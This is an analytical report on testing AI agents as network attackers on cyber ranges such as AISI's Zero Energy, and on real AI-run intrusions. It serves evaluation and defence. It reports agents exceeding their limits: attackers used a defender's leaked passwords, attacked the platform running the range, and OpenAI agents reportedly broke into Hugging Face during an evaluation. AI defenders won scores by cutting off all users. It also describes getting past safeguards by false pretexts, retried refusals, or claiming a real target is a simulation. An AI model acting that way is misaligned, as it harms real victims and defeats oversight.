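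## Why most test networks for AI agents lack defences, and tests that add them

AISI's staging platform was a copy of a real system, but most tests of AI attackers use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice or testing. One of the best known is The Last Ones, AISI's imitation of a company network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

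AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that centres on industrial equipment and that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

These results show that a model can carry out a long intrusion without help, but they are little evidence of whether hardening works, because nobody was defending the network. AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that there are "no penalties for the model for undertaking actions that would trigger security alerts". A model could scan every machine and guess thousands of passwords without consequence. AISI therefore couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

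### Why designers leave defences out

Until recently, AI agents struggled even on undefended networks. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent tools on a 46-machine network built for a Singaporean defence exercise. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and neither reached lateral movement in any of its three runs. One never got in, and the other got in but kept losing its connection. Because both tools failed without any opposition, adding a security team would not have shown whether the team could stop them.

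Designers also like to plant a route because it guarantees that the network has a solution, so they can attribute a failed run to the model. On a hardened network without a planted route, a failure may mean that the model missed a route or that none existed. Designers can also divide a planted route into steps, which is how AISI knows that Opus 4.6 got about halfway.

Every control that a designer adds may break the planted route, and repairing the route takes expert time. Tung and colleagues report that two attack paths for the three-day Singaporean exercise took up to 30 person-months of work. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's early ranges, Ghanem (2025) suggested that few realistic ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Ghanem also said that good defensive monitoring was very hard to find in capture-the-flag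 challenges, the usual test at the time, in which a player breaks into a machine to find a hidden string, the flag.

Human defenders are hard to reproduce. A team that has watched one attack will recognise the next, so repeated runs against the same team aren't comparable. Using a different team for each run would introduce differences in skill, and each team would have to stay on duty for as long as the agent kept going.

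Commercial EDR avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it adds licence fees and its behaviour can change during a test, so designers who wanted comparable results had good reasons to leave it out.

The first of these reasons no longer holds for the strongest models. AISI now expects undefended ranges to be so easy for those models that the results won't distinguish between them, and it has since built a hardened range called Zero Energy. Other researchers have added defences in several ways.

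### AI defenders on networks of 6 and 30 machines

An AI defender can start every run with the same instructions and no memory of the last attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, with 60 minutes per run. They compared two defending models, Opus 4.6 and a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

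| Defence | 6 machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a machine chosen as a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine and the defending model |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with administrator access to every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The chokepoint defenders did badly because the networks had several equivalent routes. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used the same software flaw on the other. The larger network had ten web servers with that flaw, so protecting one left the other nine vulnerable.

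On the 30-machine network, the AI defenders achieved the zeros by blocking incoming connections by default on every machine, which made every server unreachable to employees as well as intruders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored a defender by the share of flags it protected, so a defender can get full marks even if it cuts the company off from its own servers.

The defenders were also quick. On the small network, the defender with administrator access to every machine secured all six within 3 minutes, while an unopposed attacker took almost half an hour to capture its first flag. These runs therefore mostly tested whether an agent could attack a network that a defender had just locked down, and didn't test whether a defender could find and remove an established intruder.

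Central control was cheap. One Opus 4.6 defender for the 30-machine network cost $1.31, compared with $63 for 30 separate ones.

### Two professional ranges with opposite results

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two larger ranges from a company that trains military and government teams. The defender had a 30-minute head start on the attacker, the administrator passwords and a description of the network.

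The first range imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. Without a defender, the attacker needed 4 hours 11 minutes to take over 11 of the 13 machines it found. Default and reused passwords were enough, so it exploited no software flaws. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker needed 12 hours 9 minutes and took over 6 machines, but it still gained control of the domain. The defender had changed the domain's passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. That system had logged the commands that set the new passwords, so the attacker read an administrator's new password in the logs.

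The smaller model did worse as a defender. It changed no domain passwords and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour. The attacker took over 11 machines about as quickly as with no defender.

The second range is a military exercise with two organisations and about 15 machines. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take it over. With a defender present, the attacker took no machines in 6 hours 53 minutes against Opus 4.6, or in 4 hours 39 minutes against the smaller model. But the attacker would probably not have finished in seven hours even without a defender, so these runs don't show that either defender could have held out for two days.

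In June 2026, much of the same team published 20 more runs on these two ranges in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). The runs used agent software called Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI). Opus 4.6 imitated five government-backed hacking groups in turn, against each of the two defending models on each range. The researchers counted all ten runs on the company range as compromises, with between 2 and 12 machines lost. All ten runs on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

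Chance can't plausibly explain such a sharp split. Balassone and colleagues attribute it to network layout. The military range is divided into isolated segments, while the company range is comparatively flat, so an intruder with a foothold can move around.

The ranges also differed in other ways that could have contributed to the result, which weakens it as evidence for segmentation. The company range had preset passwords on its firewalls and security tools, and its domain controller stored passwords in a recoverable form. On the military range, the exposed servers had strong passwords and limits on repeated guessing. The military range also had two separate Active Directory forests, so an intruder had to break into each.

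The attackers' time limit of about five and a half hours is another problem. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, because attackers on the military range had started repeating themselves. But the same model had taken over that range in the earlier study, when it had days and no opponent.

Some cases were also scored oddly. One attacker on the company range took over two firewalls at the edge of the network and got no further. The researchers counted this as a compromise, although their definition required control of the domain or at least three machines. On the military range, an attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers counted this as a defence. Counting the first case as a defence would still leave nine compromises out of ten, so the main result would hold.

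Comparing the two defenders on the company range is more useful because the network stayed the same. Opus 4.6 lost 4.6 machines on average, and the smaller model lost 9.8. Balassone and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller model's failure to change preset passwords. In eight of the ten runs there, the attacker used such a password to take over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool for managing machines. The company in Gudekli's case made a similar mistake by not protecting its password server as part of Tier 0.

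### Endpoint protection in a Windows domain

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 in a small Windows domain with endpoint protection. They did the work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In some runs the agent followed an expert's plan, in others it wrote its own, and in the hardest runs it received only a goal. Another copy of the same model judged from the results whether each task had succeeded.

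The first scenario was a simple attack with nine tasks. Given the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine, in 17 to 33 minutes. The second scenario required several moves between machines, and the best two models completed 6 of the 10 tasks in the expert's plan.

Neither result shows whether agents can beat endpoint protection. The first scenario began on a machine where an administrator had an active session, and the agent's first task included switching the protection off. The test therefore measured whether an agent with administrator access could disable the product. It provided little evidence of how well the product would have stopped the rest of the attack. Mamun and colleagues attribute most failures to badly formed commands, unstable connections and mishandled credentials.

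The figures are also hard to generalise because they come from each model's best run. The largest of these runs used about 1.25 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), whereas AISI allowed up to 100 million per run on The Last Ones. Newer models with larger budgets would probably do better.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 tasks in its own plan. It never obtained the administrator's credentials, the remaining task, but reached the protected file by another route. On a network with a planted route, a score based only on the planned steps could therefore miss an attacker that finds a better route.

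Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 models in 2026 on an Active Directory network that it describes as "defended". Claude Mythos, starting with a stolen employee credential, gained administrator-level control in every attempt. The company used security logs and intrusion-detection sensors to verify how far each model got. Sensors that only record an attack don't stop it, so readers can't judge a network's defences unless the test report specifies which controls could block the attacker.

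### Commercial EDR in a practice domain

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) used Microsoft's commercial product, Defender XDR, on an eight-machine practice network. In this study, the language models defended the network. Between attacks, one of two models chose which of Defender's blocking rules to turn on. The researchers ran 20 attacks using NodeZero, an automated testing product sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai.

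Defender XDR blocks attacks in two ways. Customers can turn on individual rules, and a separate automatic system can cut off an account or isolate a machine. Microsoft doesn't explain in detail how the automatic system makes its decisions. In six of the eight trials, that system made more than 85% of the recorded blocks. The rules the AI defenders chose contributed very little.

One of those rules is meant to block credential theft from LSASS memory. It fired 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows activity, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials. No recorded block came within a minute of a matching attack. However, Microsoft limits how often it records these events, so the rule may have worked more often than the logs show.

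The automatic system changed during the study. On May 18, with all the optional rules turned off, it recorded 111 blocks. On May 20, it recorded 991 on the same network, although nobody had changed the configuration. A researcher who tested a different AI attacker on each day could have mistaken this change for a difference between the attackers.

Alerts from previous attacks also disrupted early trials. They made the product treat the machines as high-risk, so it isolated them, cut off user accounts and stopped the attacker's actions so effectively that several runs in a row produced almost no results. Prinos and Brush then began clearing the alerts and releasing the machines between runs.

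Resetting the security software between runs made sense for a benchmark, which needs every run to start from the same state. But a real company wouldn't do this between intrusion attempts, so the nearly empty runs may be a better guide to what a conspicuous agent would face on a second attempt.

The study couldn't test Credential Guard because the virtual machines didn't meet its hardware requirements. Designers who want to include that control need to choose test machines that support it.

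### Configuration, automated blocking and active response

In these studies, "defence" can mean three things: hardened configuration, automated blocking of actions that software flags as suspicious, and active response, in which a person or an agent investigates and changes the network to get the intruder out. The table shows which of these each test network had.

| Test network | Configuration | Automated blocking | Active response |
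|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Deliberately vulnerable | None | None |
| 6 and 30 machines | Vulnerable until the AI defender changed it | Firewall rules set by the defender | AI defender |
| Company range | Weak, with preset passwords | Some, varying with the defender | AI defender |
| Military range | Segmented, with strong passwords on exposed servers | Limits on repeated guesses | AI defender |
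| Canadian test domain | Segmented, but with administrators' credentials left on machines | Endpoint protection, switched off in the first scenario | None |
| Practice domain with Defender XDR | A few rules chosen by AI defenders between attacks | Microsoft's automatic system | None during the attack |

On the military range, Opus 4.6 responded actively, detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and finishing blocking its address 16 minutes later. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, so it never detected the attacker, but it lost no machines either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the range's existing hardening for that result. If the hardening alone was enough in that run, the active response in the other may have added little.

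Detection speed was also a poor predictor of the outcome in Balassone and colleagues' runs. A defender on the company range noticed one attacker after about 8 minutes but still lost all 12 machines, including its own.

An AI attacker may do better against some of the three kinds of defence than others. It can try many variations of an action until the blocking software fails to recognise one, and it can work faster than a human response team. Neither ability helps it use a logon right that the company has removed. A study that reports only whether "the defence" won can't separate these effects.

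### Testing one control at a time

None of the studies described so far varied a single control against an AI attacker while keeping everything else the same. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) came closer, but its attacker followed a script. AI agents proposed changes to a simulated company network, such as new firewall rules, and the researchers replayed the same attack before and after each change. Because the attacker always behaved the same way, any difference in the result came from the change.

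Frydman and colleagues also checked that the compromised machine could still reach another internal machine and the internet. This simple check rules out changes that stop an attack by breaking the network, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' scoring couldn't detect. Of the changes the full system proposed, 46.7% disrupted the attack and passed the check. When Frydman and colleagues combined successful changes, the reduction in successful attack steps levelled off at 52% after the fourth change.

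The same changes would probably hinder an AI attacker less. If a company blocks one program for copying files, a script that depends on it fails, but an agent can look for another. Frydman and colleagues exclude attackers that adapt. Their machines also ran Linux, so the results don't cover LAPS, Credential Guard or tiered Windows accounts.

### A better experiment

To measure what hardening does against AI agents, researchers could build one company network and make copies of it at several levels:

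1. Shared local administrator passwords, guessable service accounts and administrators who log on anywhere.
2. The same network with LAPS and Credential Guard.
3. The second network with tiered accounts and strict Kerberos and certificate settings.
4. The third network with segmentation.

Each agent would start on the same clerk's laptop in every copy of the network, with the same tools and the same limits on time and tokens. The first runs would have no automated blocking or active response. The researchers could then repeat the runs with blocking on, and again with a response team, to see how much protection each added.

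This design would show the effect of adding groups of controls in one order. To measure each control's effect, the researchers could start from the fourth network and remove one control at a time. Adding a single control to the first network could be misleading, because an agent that can't reuse a local password may guess a service account's password instead.

The main measure would be how often the agent reached its goal, such as control of the domain or a copy of the payroll records. The researchers would also record the time taken, the tokens used, and the number and timing of alarms. They would have to include failed runs when comparing times. If only two runs on the hardest network succeeded, and both happened to be quick, an average of successful runs could make that network look easy to break into.

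Testing each agent with several token budgets would help to separate friction (controls that slow an agent down) from barriers (controls that stop it). If an agent succeeds more often with ten times as many tokens, the controls were at least partly friction. If its success rate doesn't change, they may be barriers to that agent, although a more capable one might still get through.

Every copy would also need a set of ordinary tasks, such as opening a shared document, repairing a laptop and restoring a backup. A level of hardening that prevents employees from doing these tasks shouldn't count as a success.

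Researchers would also have to stop the agents from interfering with the experiment itself. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' runs, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a machine the two shared and used the administrator passwords in them. Other attackers that couldn't reach their targets targeted the platform that ran the range instead. Keeping the two sides on separate machines solved the first problem, and the second required a rule in the attacker's instructions.

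When a test uses commercial EDR, the researchers should also run trials at the different hardening levels in random order, instead of finishing one level before starting the next. Otherwise, a change in the product halfway through could look like an effect of hardening.

### Why ten runs are too few

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which gives an estimated success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would finish three or more of ten runs about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as often.

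The interval for the later version's 6 of 10 runs is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of 20 runs in total, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three runs about 37% of the time. The later version is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the runs on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence of that.

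Tests of hardening face the same uncertainty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs on a weak network and 30% on a hardened one. Researchers would need about 42 runs on each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four hardening levels, that is 168 runs per model. At $50 a run, the computing cost that Thesis9 reported for one model's quickest success, they would cost $8,400. Failed runs would often cost more because they use their whole budget, but many organisations could still afford the tests. Building the four networks and checking that employees could work on them would probably take far more effort than running the tests.

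Even when a defence stops every attack in a test, it takes many runs to show that the defence is reliable. If an agent fails in all ten runs on the most hardened network, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying would have a good chance of getting in.

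## Zero Energy, a hardened test network attacked by three AI models

Zero Energy is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether an AI agent can cross a hardened company network. AISI ran three OpenAI models against it and published the results on December 1, 2026. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit an attack path on its own in a network that had been through threat modelling and a security design review. Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system, what they would want and how they might get it.

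### The network

The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. SpecterOps researchers described the certificate flaws of 2021, and the company sells software for finding attack paths. It therefore seems unlikely that the network still had a dangerous certificate template or a service account with an obvious password.

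The company has three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate network, management, and research and development. A forest trusts another only if someone configures it to, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research forest. The separate management forest resembles the administrative forest that Microsoft used to recommend.

Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which should keep their credentials off ordinary machines. Computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it hard for an intruder to alter messages or relay someone else's logon. Single sign-on lets a user open several services with one logon, so the company can enforce its logon rules in one place. Endpoint protection can block suspicious programs automatically.

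Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI didn't plant an attack path in Zero Energy, so nobody knew before the first run whether one existed.

### The start and the goal

Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The computer was connected to the network, but the model had no account in any of the domains. It also had no internet access, so it couldn't look up recent research or download new tools.

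The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. To show it had succeeded, a model had to recover the password hash of that domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI gave the models this objective but no plan for reaching it.

### The results

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
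| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

Thesis9 reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate only to 92%.

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted that time with the five months AISI spent on the network. As Thesis9 points out, this compares building a test with passing it, so it doesn't show how long a human attacker would have needed.

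Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 per hour in a median run. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper per success because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours each and the rest at least 5.3, for a total of at least 124 hours. That is more than the 96 hours in four days, so AISI must have carried out some of the runs at the same time. An attacker who started 12 copies together, and stopped them all when the first succeeded, would have had the hash in 5 hours 18 minutes for roughly $600, though 12 copies would also have made much more noise than one.

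### How certain the success rates are

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, and its interval starts at about 72%. The difference between 74% and 100% hardly matters to a company, because an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 74% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once about 93% of the time.

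The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is also very unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, equally good models would produce a split of 12 out of 12 against 0 out of 3 about once in 455 times.

Sol's failures are harder to interpret because AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The network may have kept Sol out altogether, or it may only have slowed Sol down so much that each run ended too early. A model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, which might be enough for an attacker with a large budget.

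The ranking applies only to these three models. AISI plans to test models from other laboratories on Zero Energy.

### How the models worked

AISI's technical report says that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built tools or repaired broken ones. They drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

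BloodHound maps only existing permissions and logons, so an agent that studies how a service behaves can discover an attack path that BloodHound doesn't show. Zero Energy's builders could remove the paths they knew about, but not one that depended on a technique nobody had thought of yet.

AISI says no model had behaved like this on its earlier ranges, and it sees the change as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. Sol's failure on the same network supports that reading. But the earlier ranges contained planted routes, so models had less need for research there, and part of the change may come from the harder test.

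AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time AISI ran them. AISI has raised its forecasts of AI cyber capability several times this year and sees no evidence that progress is slowing.

### The router error

AISI meant the models to start outside the network and first break into one of the company's external machines. But the range's router was misconfigured, so a model could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network and reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly from its own computer.

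This made the test easier and is the most serious flaw in the experiment. The results can't show that the Astra models would have got in from outside. They are more useful as evidence about lateral movement, which begins after an intruder has got in. AISI describes the starting point as, in effect, an assumed compromise.

Even as a test of lateral movement, Zero Energy had an unusual starting point, because the models had better network access than most intruders with a foothold but no account. The intruder at the furniture maker had the clerk's account, which was enough to read the directory, request Kerberos tickets and perhaps obtain certificates. The models started without any of these abilities, but they could connect to domain controllers and internal services that a well-segmented network might hide from a clerk's laptop.

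The error also makes Zero Energy a poor test of segmentation. Firewall rules that depend on where a connection comes from don't help if an intruder can fake the origin. The models may have had to deal with other internal divisions, but they started on the far side of an important one.

The mistake is realistic, though. Experts had reviewed the network's design, but the router didn't follow it. One setting can expose a company in this way even when its design is sound, and CISA's red teams found similar gaps between plan and practice in real organisations.

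AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range. Some runs will start outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

### Credential Guard and missing updates

AISI turned off Windows' virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, because it didn't work well with the range's nested virtualization, in which one virtual machine runs inside another. Prinos and Brush had a similar problem with their practice domain. The lack of this protection can only have helped the models, but it is hard to say by how much.

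Credential Guard would not have protected the hash the models were looking for, because it doesn't cover the database on a domain controller. It could have mattered earlier in the attack, if a model stole an administrator's hash or ticket from the memory of another machine. Virtualization-based security also supports other defences, including one that checks code before it runs in the Windows kernel. With these turned on, the operating system itself would have been harder for a model to attack.

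The machines also had no updates from September 2026 or later, so they lacked at least two months of security fixes in the November tests. A model may have exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. One missing update can matter a lot, as with the Certighost flaw in the certificate service.

This caveat weakens the claim that the models can beat a fully updated network. It is less reassuring for ordinary companies, many of which are slow to install updates. The models also could gain less from old software because they had no internet access and had to rely on what they already knew or could work out. A real attacker's agent could download the public exploit code for each missing update.

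### No security team

Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, and no person or AI system investigated its alerts or tried to remove the intruder. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have stayed hidden from a security team or recovered after losing access.

A good team of defenders might have made a large difference. At the water utility that CISA tested, staff took compromised machines off the network within 20 minutes, while even the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. The models' experiments on unfamiliar services probably also cause errors and odd traffic that defenders could notice.

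But many teams are slower than that. The defenders in CISA's 2022 exercise missed an intrusion that lasted for months. And if an attacker started either Astra model at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a run of median length would finish before work began on Monday.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra 52% on evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Yet only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy. The evasion challenges are short, separate tasks, so they only roughly indicate how a model would fare against a security team over 15 hours. Still, this result suggests that the absence of a security team may have been a real advantage for the models.

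### A small network without people

The simulated company is smaller than most real ones and has no users, legacy systems or cloud services. AISI notes that fully on-premises networks are now unusual.

Zero Energy's small size made the attack easier, because the models had fewer machines to search. In most other ways, I expect a real network to be easier to break into, because Zero Energy had none of the phished employees, forgotten password files or weakly protected cloud tenants that CISA's red teams and Storm-0501 exploited.

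An agent on a real network would have far more material to read, most of it useless, and real employees might notice and report something strange. An agent would mainly need patience to deal with these difficulties, and agents have plenty of it. The models' success is therefore worrying, because the test network had little clutter and fewer of the ordinary mistakes that human intruders rely on.

### A narrow goal

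The models only had to recover one hash. They didn't have to copy research files, encrypt servers or keep their access after someone noticed them. They also knew exactly what to look for, while a real intruder may first have to find out where the valuable data are.

This caveat matters less than the others. The built-in Administrator account controls the whole research domain and is exempt from authentication policies, and its hash works in place of the password where NTLM is still in use. An intruder with the hash would still have work to do, but would no longer face most of the barriers inside that domain.

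AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved them. That description is fair for this network, but it doesn't apply to one with a working router, current updates, Credential Guard and an alert security team, where the models might do worse.

### The missing safeguards

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one answer. But one answer would not be enough for a 15-hour intrusion, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter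 limits to those it considers risky.

OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra since the version AISI tested. The company offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved security users through a programme called Daybreak, and still monitors how they use it.

Disabling the models' safeguards was the right choice for this experiment, because safeguards affect who can use a model for an attack, not whether a network can withstand it. A company also can't count on other developers to apply the same safeguards. If a model of similar ability became available for anyone to download, attackers could remove its safeguards.

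OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did. A model may be more willing to continue an attack if it believes the target is a simulation rather than a real company, so an attacker could try telling it that a real target is a simulation.

### Why the results can't rank the controls

The full set of defences didn't stop the Astra models. AISI ran the models on only one version of the network and didn't add or remove controls one at a time, so the results can't show which control failed.

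Attacks can succeed 100% of the time even when some controls work perfectly. If a network has ten attack paths and hardening closes nine, a capable agent that tries them all will succeed every time both before and after the hardening, so the success rate won't reflect the nine closed paths. Strong service account passwords may have stopped the Astra models completely, as they stopped CISA's red team, and the models may have used another path.

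Knowing the exact path a model took wouldn't answer the question either. If a run went through a certificate service, for instance, fixing that service might stop the model, or the model might take another path that takes an hour longer. AISI would have to fix the service and run the model again to find out.

How much each control slowed the models is just as uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, but signed traffic could have added ten of those hours or none. Nobody ran the models on an unhardened copy of Zero Energy, so there is no baseline. The Last Ones can't be used as one because its layout, goal and planted route differ as well as its defences. AISI acknowledges that it can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is.

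GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs might reveal more about which controls work than the Astra models' successes, which show only that those models found some way around the controls. A control that repeatedly stopped Sol was at least an obstacle to one capable attacker. But an agent can also get stuck because it misreads an error message or loses track of its plan, and that reveals little about the control.

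### OpenAI's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel during expert-led tests and built working exploits for them.

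OpenAI says that a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which is not the model that failed on Zero Energy. OpenAI calls the two its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

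AISI says its results support the Critical rating, mainly because of the second criterion. The Astra models clearly worked from a high-level goal, and AISI describes some of their methods as original. The evidence that they worked "from start to finish" is weaker, because the router error let them skip the break-in and the task ended with a hash. Whether the target counts as hardened depends on how much weight the missing updates and Credential Guard are given.

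Irregular reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with 11 successes out of 11 on Zero Energy. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". A network of many machines gives an attacker more chances than a single well-protected product, and Zero Energy had gaps that a fully hardened network would not have. The models may also have had different amounts of time and computing power in the two evaluations.

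Irregular's results for the older model, Sol, fit AISI's better. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol could find unknown flaws in mobile operating systems and databases, but had clear limitations against hardened targets. It solved 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's hardest set. On simpler simulations of network attacks, however, Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run while Sol never solved it, a difference that a company could not have predicted from those two scores alone.

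## Real intrusions run with AI agents

AISI chose the models, the goal and the target for Zero Energy, and nobody defended the target. In a real intrusion, the attacker makes those choices, and the victim may have people monitoring for attacks. Investigators have now published several cases in which AI agents did much of the work, though most of the published detail concerns the attackers rather than the networks they crossed. Agents can also break in without a criminal or spy directing them. The evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

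### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations at once. Anthropic published the case that November and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, report that agents carried out 80% to 90% of the operation.

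People chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that people did at most 20 minutes of work in key phases, while Claude worked for several hours, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own study of misuse, describes how the group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security-testing tools. Claude ran the tools, read the results and decided what to do next, from reconnaissance to copying the data. It moved between machines by logging on remotely and by exploiting flaws in internal services. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

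Unique passwords and tiered accounts would restrict the first of those routes, updates would restrict the second, and segmentation would restrict both. But Anthropic saw the campaign through the attackers' use of its model, so it could not easily judge how each victim had configured its network. The case shows that an agent could move through some real networks in 2025, but not how well those networks were defended.

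The agent's supplier caught the group, which is an unusual way for intruders to be detected. An attacker can avoid it by using a model that nobody monitors.

### How often attackers use AI for lateral movement

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement. Fewer than 12 used it for remote services, such as remote desktop and SMB, which attackers often use to move inside a company. Of the 13,873 malicious actions in the study, about 97 (0.7%) were lateral movement. Attacks on Active Directory and Kerberos were also rare. By contrast, 69% of the accounts used AI to develop tools, mostly malware.

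The figure may be low for several reasons. Many of these people may never have got into a network, so they had nowhere to move. Others may already have had a tool such as BloodHound, which finds attack paths without a language model. The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so an attacker who ran another company's model inside the victim's network would not appear in it.

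Attackers are doing more work inside networks. From the first half of the year to the second, attempts to list a network's accounts rose by 8.9%, and the share of attackers whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The 54 attackers who used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all attackers. I would not make much of that gap, because the scoring gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement.

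In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Google's incident responders similarly report that attackers used AI especially in the early phases of an attack, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures. By November 2026, Google was warning of an "inflection point" in the hacking threat (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*), so figures from 2025 may already understate the problem.

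### A ransomware attack in under ten hours

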